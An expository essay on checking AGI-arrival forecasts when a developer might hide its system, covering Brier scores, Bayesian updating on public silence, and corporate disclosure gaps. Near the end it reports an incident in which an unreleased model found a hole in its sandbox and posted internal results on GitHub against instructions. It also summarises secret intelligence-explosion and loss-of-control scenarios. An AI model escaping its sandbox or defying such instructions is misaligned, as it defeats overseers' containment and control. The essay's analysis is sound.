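# Secret AGI and the problem of checking forecasts of its arrival

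## What would it take to check a forecast that AGI will arrive by a given date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ, sometimes greatly, and nobody has the authority to impose one, but people have forecast AGI's arrival since the 1950s. "Arrival" here means the moment a system meeting the stated definition first exists, whether or not anyone outside the organisation that built it knows. Because the public judges forecasts by what it can see, a forecast that seemed to have failed could be correct if a company or state had secretly built an AGI. An unverifiable claim to have built one might also make a bad forecast look good. How much secrecy interferes with checking a forecast depends on what checking involves even when nobody is hiding anything.

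### A definition, a sign and a judge

Some arrival forecasts give a date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), has long held that a computer will pass the Turing test (convincing a human judge in conversation that it is human) by 2029. Other forecasts give a probability by a date, such as "40% by the end of 2030". People answer the two forms differently, though the answers should agree, since a forecaster's median date is the year by which they put the chance at 50%. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the essayist Scott Alexander, revisits a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace questioned 352 AI scientists. They gave 2020 as the year in which AI would have an even chance of classifying images, but also put the chance that it would do so by 2026 at 50%.

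Checking either kind of forecast requires a definition of what was forecast, an observable sign that it has happened, and a person or panel to decide whether the sign has appeared.

Grace's survey also showed how much a forecast depends on the definition of human-level AI. The median answer was 2061 when the question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2138 when the question was when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace meant these as two wordings of one question. A judge in 2100 who had only the headline "experts predict human-level AI" would not know whether the predicted date had passed decades ago or was still decades away.

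For a sign to help check a forecast, observers must be able to recognise it, and someone must notice it. In 2019 a poker program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion. Three judges later agreed that this met the survey's milestone of playing well enough to win that tournament. Grace kept the item when she repeated the survey in 2022, and the median respondent expected the milestone to be reached in 2027, although the Pluribus result had been public for three years. Alexander takes seriously the possibility that some respondents assumed a listed item must mean something harder than what had already happened.

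Judges can disagree about whether a forecast came true even when nothing is concealed from them, as Kurzweil's record shows. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false; they could not classify 11%. Investigations that Kurzweil himself commissioned, covering the same decade, found 102 of 108 predictions correct on one count and 127 of 147 on another.

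### What could count against the forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory counts as scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Bare statements of existence, such as "An AGI will exist some day," fail this test. A single working system would verify that statement, but no number of years without one could refute it, because AGI could still arrive later.

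A deadline makes a forecast of AGI refutable in principle. "An AGI will exist by the end of 2030" is false if no AGI exists anywhere at any moment up to that date, and someone could in principle establish this because it covers a limited time and a limited number of places. Similarly, someone could refute "There is a raven in this box" if they could open the box and look. But to refute the AGI forecast, people would have to see into every place where someone might have built one. A single public demonstration would refute the opposite forecast, "no AGI before 2031", but confirming it would take the same exhaustive search.

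Following Popper, Armstrong and colleagues require a prediction to be falsifiable, and they count every falsifiable statement about future AI as one. They reason that a real prediction should lead a person who believes it to expect different things from a person who does not. When an author is unclear, they try to extract a falsifiable claim. When one forecaster announces an "Omega point" for 2040, for example, the reader has to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. They apply the method even to philosophers who deny making predictions. J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of certain logical statements about itself. Armstrong and colleagues take from this the weaker but testable claim that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI. They admit that the extracted version usually rules out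 much less than the original seemed to.

Their requirement concerns the form of a statement and leaves open whether anyone will be able to make the observation. In the earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala wrote that verifiable predictions are open to falsification "(in theory)", a qualification that hardly mattered for most of the predictions they examined.

Those predictions came from a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Before any analysis, Stuart Armstrong used a good deal of judgement to reduce each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given 50% likelihood if there was one, and the median member's estimate if it came from a group of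 experts. If a prediction dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he kept that date unchanged.

The resulting dates vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years when those beyond 2100 are excluded. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. A popular explanation is that such a date makes the work sound relevant without any risk of the forecaster being proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters place AI at the end of their own expected lifespan. The data did not support it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of that point. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them made before the slump in AI funding and interest in the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala did not argue that these predictions had really failed, and hardly needed to, given the computers of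 the period.

The best-known conclusion from the database, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post for her research group AI Impacts, Grace (2016) noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It did have a column for predictions based on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a predictor had reached a date. In that column, 62 entries were marked and 33 were not, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that the paper reported. Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, but by then the 2014 paper had repeated the finding.

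In Armstrong's replacement breakdown, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He called the data incredibly sparse, which seems right for 95 entries spread over four groups. The groups do look different, but the exact figures are not reliable. The error does not affect the wide scatter of dates.

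### Scoring a probability

A forecast that names a single year simply fails when the year passes and no AGI has appeared. A probability does not fail so cleanly. Someone who gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 has not been refuted if it arrives, nor if it doesn't. Forecasters deal with this by measuring error, most often with the Brier score, which takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

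Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and Ben gives 30%. If AGI arrives by then, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

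Because the difference is squared, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, they should expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

One score is weak evidence of skill, since a careful forecaster can be unlucky. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day and can average their scores over hundreds of them. AGI, on any one definition, first arrives only once, and Armstrong and Sotala give this lack of feedback as a main reason to expect poor timeline predictions. The formula also needs an outcome, which somebody has to enter as a 1 or a 0.

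### Vagueness and invisibility

Vagueness can keep the judge from checking the forecast, because people who look at the same system may disagree about whether it is an AGI. Invisibility is a different obstacle, because people cannot look at the system and may not know it exists.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 led to prominent but vague claims about AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra was the model that had reached it. The launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker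 Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, was less guarded and wrote that AGI had arrived.

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found researchers who disagreed. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected that people would soon find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the public evidence could not support a finding of AGI because no definition of the term was stable enough to judge it against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term but allowed that it was "sort of" here.

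Much of the argument centered on one test, ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software around a model that governs what it can carry over from one step to the next) and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, so even a perfect score falls well short of showing that ability.

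Other definitions set different standards. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester describes a first stage of AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision, and considers that this stage is now arriving. A system could easily meet Forrester's standard and fail OpenAI's. Independent measures also did not all show a leap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor, on the then-current version of the general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

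Outsiders had incomplete information about Astra. ARC Prize could not read the reasoning that the second harness preserved, and OpenAI revised several published scores after launch. But hidden facts explained little of the disagreement, since Walsh and Huang could have agreed on every benchmark score and still given opposite answers. If Ana had put 80% on AGI by the end of 2026, her Brier score would be 0.04 with Huang as judge and 0.64 with Walsh.

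Forecasters can reduce this problem by fixing the test, the pass mark and the conditions in advance in a question's resolution criteria, the rules that decide its answer. A question that specified only a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have resolved yes with one harness and no with the other, so a careful author would name the harness. People may still object that the test measures the wrong thing, but they will agree on the answer.

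Careful wording helps much less when a system is secret. The question "By the end of September 2026, will a model exist that can score above 50% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness?" is about as precise as such questions get. But if OpenAI had trained Astra and told nobody, the best public result would have been about 30%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, based on the scores that *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) lists for rival models. A conscientious judge working from the public record would have entered a 0 when the true answer was 1. The judge of a forecast of AGI's arrival would face the same problem if AGI existed without the public knowing.

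## How does the possibility of a secret system undermine the check?

In spring 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people expect AGI soon, predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that AGI would still not be imminent. Suppose that by then no company or government has announced an AGI, no employee has revealed one, and no outsider has noticed the effects of one. Most people would judge this prediction correct and any prediction that AGI would exist by then wrong. If a developer has secretly built an AGI, both judgments would be mistaken.

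### The argument in steps

"Public silence" here means that nobody outside the project has seen any sign of an AGI. The argument then runs:

1. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a date is true if an AGI exists by that date, whether or not the public knows.
2. The judge of the forecast has only public evidence.
3. A company or state could have an AGI by that date and hide it so well that the public evidence would look the same as if no AGI existed.
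4. So when the date comes and there is public silence, the judge cannot tell whether an AGI exists.
5. So public silence neither refutes a forecast that AGI would arrive nor confirms a forecast that it would not.

If no one has announced AGI by the end of 2029, someone who forecast it by then can defend the forecast by saying that the system exists but its owner is hiding it. The lack of an announcement also does not confirm the forum writer's other claim, that AGI is not imminent, because a developer could be a month away from finishing one in secret.

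The forum writer's reasons included chatbots' everyday mistakes, low scores on public reasoning tests, no clear effect on productivity, and calm financial markets. All of these concern AI that the public could use or watch in 2025. They are evidence against an AGI in a private laboratory only if private systems are not far ahead of public ones.

Philosophers of science call a claim like this an auxiliary assumption, because it connects a theory to something people can observe. As *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* explains, when an auxiliary assumption is false, a prediction may fail although the theory behind it is right, or come true although the theory is wrong. For forecasts of AGI, the important auxiliary assumption is that the public would know if AGI had been built.

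The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third is true if it means only that such concealment is possible. But that possibility does not make silence worthless as evidence. Suppose a friend nearly always phones when she gets home. If she hasn't phoned, she may be home, but you have some reason to think she isn't, and the less often she forgets, the stronger that reason is.

### How much silence should change a forecast

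Let p be the probability, before anyone considers the silence, that an AGI exists by the date. Let s be the concealment probability, the chance that an AGI, if it existed by the date, would still be unknown to the public on that date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an AGI exists despite the silence:

P(AGI exists, given public silence) = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

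The numerator, ps, is the chance of an AGI that nobody outside knows about. The denominator is the total chance of silence, which also includes 1 − p, the chance that there is no AGI.

If p = 0.5 and s = 0.05, then an AGI exists by the date in 500 of 1,000 possible futures, and in 25 of those it is still secret. The other 500 futures have no AGI. The public therefore hears nothing in 525 futures. An AGI exists in 25 of these, so if the public has heard nothing, the chance that an AGI exists falls from 50% to 4.8%.

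The table gives the chance that an AGI exists despite silence for three starting probabilities and four values of s.

| Probability before the silence (p) | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 82% | 90% |

Silence is evidence against AGI unless concealment is certain, as in the last column. At s = 0.5, though, the evidence is weak.

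The effect is simpler in odds, because silence multiplies the odds that an AGI exists by s. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which fall to 1 to 20 if s = 0.05. Two people who disagree about how likely it is that an AGI exists, but agree about s, should therefore cut their odds by the same factor.

Secrecy makes little difference to people who already thought AGI very unlikely. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argued that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, and put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Even with p at 1 in 1,000 and s at 0.5, the chance that an AGI existed would be only 1 in 2,000 if none had been announced by the end of 2032. But for someone who started at 50%, with the same s, the chance that the negative forecast is false would still be 33%.

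The formula also applies outside AI. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses an equivalent one, from the philosopher Michael Strevens, to explain why beliefs survive contrary evidence. It treats a failed prediction as evidence against a main hypothesis h and an auxiliary assumption a taken together:

P(h, given the failure) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

If h is "an AGI exists by the date" and a is "the public knows about it", then P(h) is p and P(a given h) is 1 − s. Substituting these gives ps / (ps + 1 − p) again. The failed prediction shows that h and a are not both true, and how much to doubt each one depends on the probabilities.

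Both versions assume that there will be silence if there is no AGI. The claims about GPT-6 Astra suggest that this may not always hold, because a developer might wrongly persuade the judge that it has an AGI. Allowing for such false alarms changes the result only slightly. If they had a 10% chance of happening when no AGI existed, then with p and s both at 0.5, the chance of AGI given silence would be 36% instead of 33%.

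### Secrets that last a few months

A secret doesn't have to last forever to spoil a forecast's check. It only has to last past the deadline.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI first arrives in any given year, spread evenly over the months, and that the developer takes six months to tell the public. An AGI would then be secret on 1 January 2030 only if it had arrived in the second half of 2029, and the chance of that is about 5%. More generally:

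chance of an undisclosed AGI on a given date ≈ yearly arrival probability × mean disclosure gap in years

The disclosure gap is the time between when an organisation first has a capability and when the public learns of it. The gap can differ between developers. If it is equally likely to be two months or ten, the two cases give chances of 1.7% and 8.3%, which average 5%.

Transfusion medicine uses the same calculation. For some weeks after an infection, a donor's blood can carry a virus while the test is still negative. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study of donors in Benin, estimates the risk that remains after testing by multiplying the yearly rate of new infections by the length of this "window period" in years. The window was 22 days for HIV and 66 days for hepatitis C, so if new infections with the two viruses were equally common, testing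 would miss hepatitis C three times as often.

The researchers in Benin could count new infections among repeat blood donors, but nobody can count arrivals of AGI. The 10% is therefore only a forecaster's opinion, and the result is no more reliable than that opinion.

The shortcut also requires a roughly constant arrival rate in the period before the date. Suppose a forecaster still gives 10% for 2029 but puts eight of those ten points in the second half of the year. With a six-month gap, the chance of a secret AGI on New Year's Day is then 8%, not the 5% the shortcut gives. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research may well expect arrival dates to bunch like this. The shortcut also fails for very long gaps, since a yearly chance of 10% and a gap of twelve years would give an impossible 120%.

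The gap also gives an estimate of s. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive in the four years before 1 January 2030, spread evenly at ten points a year, and expects a gap of six months. Five of the 40 points fall in the last six months, so s is 5/40, or 12.5%. If no AGI has been announced by 1 January 2030, the forecaster can rule out the other 35 points. That leaves 5 points for a secret AGI and 60 for no AGI, so the chance that a secret AGI exists is 5/65, or 7.7%.

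If the forecast had covered only 2029, half of its ten points would have fallen in the last six months, and s would have been 50%. A temporary secret therefore weakens the check on a one-year forecast much more than the check on a four-year one. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass before the public hears of a new frontier capability. That delay would put s between 6% and 19% in the four-year example. By AGI, Kokotajlo means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

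### What secrecy does to the scores

Suppose Carla gives a 0.9 chance that an AGI will exist by the end of 2029, and Dev gives 0.2. No one announces an AGI by then, so the judge records the outcome as 0. Carla's Brier score is 0.81 and Dev's is 0.04, which makes Dev look like a much better forecaster. But if a secret AGI did exist, the judge should have recorded a 1, and Carla would have scored 0.01 and Dev 0.64.

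Concealment can cause the answer to whether AGI has arrived to be recorded as no when it is really yes, but it can't cause the opposite error. Every error it causes favours whoever gave the lower probability, so the errors don't cancel out over many questions.

Given the silence on the day, Dev still has a better expected score than Carla unless the chance of a secret AGI is above 55%, the midpoint of their two forecasts. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.05, that chance is only 4.8%.

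The judge's dependence on public evidence also changes which forecast earns the best expected score. If the judge enters a 1 only when the public knows of an AGI, the chance of a 1 is p(1 − s). If Carla believes that p is 0.9 and s is 0.5, she should report 0.45 to get the best expected score, although her answer to the question as written, whether an AGI will exist, is 0.9. If she reports 0.9, she will look overconfident even if she is right about both numbers.

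### Blaming secrecy after the deadline

Now suppose Carla never mentioned secrecy when she gave her forecast. In January 2030, she says that she was right and that the AGI must be hidden.

Adding something nobody has seen is sometimes a legitimate way to rescue a theory. Gershman recalls that the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity until Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated, in 1845, that an unknown planet could be pulling on it. A year later astronomers found Neptune with a telescope. Le Verrier then tried to explain a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it does not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

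Astronomers could check both hypotheses by looking for the planets, but the claim that "somebody, somewhere, has a secret AGI" doesn't specify where to look. It is closer to another of Gershman's examples, in which George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the theory that light travels through an "ether". They proposed electrical effects of exactly the size needed to explain why an experiment had not detected the ether. Popper complained that this explanation "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment."

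Suppose that in 2025 Carla would have put s at 0.05. Silence should then lower her confidence from 90% to 31%. In January 2030, however, she reasons that if an AGI exists and nobody knows about it, it must be secret. That is true, but she mistakenly enters it into the formula as s = 1 and stays at 90%. Her estimate of s must not rely on the silence, because otherwise she is using the evidence against her forecast as a reason to ignore that evidence.

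She is right that a secret AGI is more likely after the silence than before it. Its probability has risen from 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05) to 31%. But the silence has also ruled out an AGI that the public knew about, which had a probability of 85.5%.

Carla could have good reasons to raise s after the deadline, but silence alone is not one of them. If a company admitted in 2030 that it had hidden a weaker system for two years, that would be new evidence that hiding AI is easier than everyone had thought.

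*When Rituals Fail* describes communities that explain away a failed rainmaking ritual by blaming somebody who broke a taboo, or by deciding that the ritual was not pure enough. The paper applies Gershman's argument that this can be rational when the original belief is strong enough. Similarly, someone who starts at 90% confidence in AGI by the deadline and has always put s at 0.5 should still be at 82% if the deadline passes in silence. So a forecaster who still believes that AGI has arrived isn't necessarily being evasive. But Gershman's argument doesn't show that the original 90% was reasonable, and he warns that strong starting beliefs can sometimes lead people to preposterous ones.

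### Stating s in advance

Carla could have avoided the problem by giving both numbers in 2025: a 90% chance that an AGI would exist by the end of 2029 and, if one did, a 5% chance that the public would not know. Together these imply an 85.5% chance that the public would know of an AGI by then. That claim can be tested, and if the public knew of no AGI on New Year's Day 2030, her Brier score would be 0.73.

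If she had stated s = 0.5, her forecast would have given only a 45% chance of public knowledge, and silence would have given her a much better score of 0.20. But if AGI had arrived publicly, she would have scored 0.30, compared with 0.02 for s = 0.05. A high value of s improves a forecaster's score if there is silence but worsens it if the developer announces its AGI. If she had stated s = 1, everybody could have seen in 2025 that silence would never count against her.

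If a deadline passes with no publicly known AGI, that single result cannot test p, the forecast probability that AGI exists by then, separately from s, the probability that an existing AGI is still secret. A forecast of 90% with s = 0.5 gives the same chance of public knowledge, 45%, as a forecast of 45% with s = 0. The judge could not tell which forecaster had the better estimate of when AGI would arrive.

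Later disclosure can show whether a secret system existed. At the end of 2022 there was no public sign of a model as strong as GPT-4, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported having had the model since August 2022. If a developer revealed in 2031 that it had an AGI by the end of 2029, and could prove the date, the judge could change the recorded outcome from 0 to 1 and rescore every forecaster.

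Continued silence is also evidence that no AGI existed by the deadline. Suppose p is 0.5, and s, the chance that an AGI from before 1 January 2030 is still secret, is 0.5 on that date and halves every year. The probability that one existed by the deadline is then 33% on that date, 20% after one year, 11% after two and 6% after three. These numbers assume that no other evidence emerges. If a company unveiled an AGI in 2032, people would still need to find out when it first worked.

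### Whether an unseen AGI would matter

If an AGI stays in a laboratory and has no visible effects, perhaps it doesn't matter whether a forecast of its arrival was correct. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) probably makes the best case for this view, although it is mainly about publicly known AGI.

They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable, because a bomb explodes, and it changed the world almost immediately. They argue that the arrival of AGI will be neither obvious nor immediately transformative. In their view, no particular level of capability suddenly changes AI's effect on the world. Its economic effects depend on companies developing products, training staff and reorganising their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what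 people allow it to do. They conclude that even a public declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. If so, a secret AGI would seem to matter even less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the secret would last. They think secrecy is infeasible when hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills, most of them in private companies. Even if a country did gain a lead of a few months, they don't think it would be decisive.

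Other writers worry about what a developer could do with the system before the public learned of it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company that secretly uses AI to build better AI at an increasing pace. People outside the company would have no part in the most important decisions about it. The post calls this scenario "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". It also suggests that large projects will become easier to hide once AI systems can do the work, which answers the point about hundreds of thousands of people. Kokotajlo expects that only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know about the newest systems. He fears that secrecy would make it more likely that people lose control of an AGI, or that a small group uses one to gain power.

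The *AI 2027* scenario, from Kokotajlo's group, takes this worry much further. Its defence officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the passage as part of a "speculative smorgasbord" of security fears. The word "speculative" seems fair, since the passage describes a fictional future and nobody has observed anything like it.

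Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but a company doing secret AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy before it uses an AGI in that research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks in AI research too, but they accept that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, and they support early warning systems for it. An early warning would be useful only if such an AI could matter before its effects were obvious.

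Their objection is therefore strongest against an AGI that stays secret for years while its owner makes little use of it, and much weaker against one that a developer uses heavily for six months and then reveals. Heavy use would probably leave more traces, which would lower s. The forum writer predicted that no AGI would exist on 1 January 2030, so an unnoticed AGI of either kind would still make that prediction false.

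## How long do AI companies keep their strongest systems out of public view?

Kokotajlo cited no examples to support his guess of a three-to-nine-month disclosure gap, but his essay does give reasons to expect a longer gap for AGI than for today's models. AI companies have since revealed enough dates to test parts of his argument.

### Why the gap might grow

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to keep it secret for some months by default. He thinks its leaders would then try to keep it secret for longer while the system automated their research and built stronger successors. AI companies are likely to tighten their security, partly by letting each team know only about its own work, which would make the secret easier to keep. An AGI could also do much of the research itself, so fewer people would need to know about it than knew about Dragonfly and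 Maven, two Google projects that became public in 2018. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analysed drone footage for the Pentagon.

The leaders would also have more to fear from publicity. Kokotajlo lists a public backlash, competitors who race harder to catch up, and opponents at home or abroad who might slow the project or shut it down. He expects the company to hide AGI mainly from the public, outside scientists and most of its own staff. He thinks it would tell the White House, and that the Chinese government would find out by itself.

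One of these motives looks weaker given another of Kokotajlo's views. He used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals speed up, but he now thinks they will go about as fast as they can anyway. If so, a developer gains less from silence than its leaders may think. His prediction could still hold, because it requires only that leaders believe they would gain from silence.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that he could be wrong about secrecy if AGI requires a training method that is hard to conceal. Online learning, in which a model keeps improving through millions of live conversations with customers, might be one such method. A company that needed it would have to release its strongest system to the public. Kokotajlo expects that an AGI built in the next few years could do without online learning, but says he would be glad to be wrong.

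*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* starts from the observation that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than the ones they sell. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's guess if six months of progress is modest, because a company's internal models could then be six months ahead of its products without being much better.

The post warns that a six-month delay may come to mean a large gap in capability. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every eight months and a company releases each model four months after building it. Its best internal model is then about 1.4 times as capable as its best public one. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same four-month delay leaves the internal model four times as capable. Progress would look smooth inside the company, while outsiders would see larger and larger jumps between releases. A commenter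 on the post doubts that this would matter so much, because better AI is not always more useful and cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. That seems fair for most customers, but it applies less to a company that uses the model mainly for research.

### What secrecy would cost

A company gives things up when it hides its best model, and the post goes through the main costs.

The most obvious reason to release a model is revenue, since AI companies earn money by selling access. According to the post, though, once AI can do AI research, a company may get more from using its best system than from selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same case in more detail. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. If a company could go from hundreds of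 them to the equivalent of tens of millions, they argue, income from licences would look small by comparison. Selling the system would also let competitors use it. They think this could matter a great deal in a market where the first company to reach AGI might gain a lead that nobody could close.

This reply depends on AI that can replace researchers, and a company needs income before it has built such AI. It could keep selling weaker models, or give a few rich clients, such as quantitative trading firms, limited access to the stronger one. Competition limits how long it could do so, since customers will leave if a rival offers something better. According to the post, a developer with a large secret lead could build small, cheap models that match whatever its rivals have released, and keep most of its computing power for itself.

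Investors are a harder problem, and the post's view of them is tentative. It estimates that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private companies have paid for projects of that size before. The Gorgon natural gas project cost energy firms $54 billion, and the Channel Tunnel cost private backers about $21 billion in current money. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, but it already had the fastest-growing app of all time. The estimated range is too wide to settle much, and investors in a gas field already know what gas is worth. These examples show that enough private money exists, but not that investors would commit it without seeing a public product.

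Safe Superintelligence plans no intermediate products and says it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep every earlier system in-house, including any that people might regard as AGI. Both the company and its aim are public, however, so investors know what they are funding.

A successful public product also helps a company hire. Talented researchers can find well-paid work in many places, and the post suggests they like the status of working on something important and well known. But it also argues that hiring will matter less as AI takes over more of the work. A company that kept selling its older models would also keep most of its fame, so I doubt hiring alone would force it to reveal a new one.

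Kokotajlo also recognises that the need for customer data is an obstacle to secrecy, but there is an easier way around it than either essay mentions. OpenAI (2023) trained GPT-4 partly on feedback from users of ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model. A developer can therefore collect data from the public through a weaker product while keeping the stronger one hidden. This would not be enough if AGI had to learn from its own conversations with customers, and nobody knows whether it would have to.

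Leaks are another risk, because hundreds of employees are bad at keeping a secret. The post's main reply is that AI workers would be better at it. A company can monitor everything an AI system writes, erase its memory, question it as invasively as the company likes and keep it inside the company at all times. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its junior staff to other teams, since a wave of departures would look suspicious, and use AI to watch internal computers for potential whistleblowers.

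A recent incident gives some reason to doubt that AI workers are so discreet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff told an unreleased model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries to a public contest. Better monitoring may prevent such accidents, and OpenAI has added some. For now, a company that replaces talkative employees with AI may find that the AI leaks information too.

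### Dated cases

Companies' own statements let readers separate the disclosure gap from the release gap, which is the time between when a capability first exists and when outsiders can use it. In the table, "existed by" gives the earliest date a public source supports, though most of these systems probably existed in some form before then.

| System | Existed by | Public learned of it | Outsiders could use it | Disclosure gap | Release gap |
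|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023; invited testers earlier | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | OpenAI planned no release for "many months" | Unknown | Many months planned |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026, through a leak | Selected customers by 26 March; no general release | At least 30 days | About a month for selected customers |
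| OpenAI's long-horizon model | About May 2026 | About May 2026 | Still internal on 20 July 2026 | Unknown | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, selected organisations first | Unknown | At least 27 days |

GPT-4 has the longest disclosure gap in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with the model, dates the end of training to August 2022. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, called the March 2023 release much anticipated, so people expected a new model, but they did not know what it could do. By then OpenAI had shown it to more than 50 outside experts, whom it began recruiting in August. A company can evidently keep a model's abilities secret for months even when dozens of outsiders have seen it.

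The seven-month gap depends on what counts as GPT-4. OpenAI spent much of that time making the model safer and more useful, and the system card treats the early and launch versions separately. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before releasing it to the public. A judge dating the arrival of AGI would similarly have to choose between the end of training and the point when the system worked well enough to meet the definition, and a forecast's deadline could fall between those two dates.

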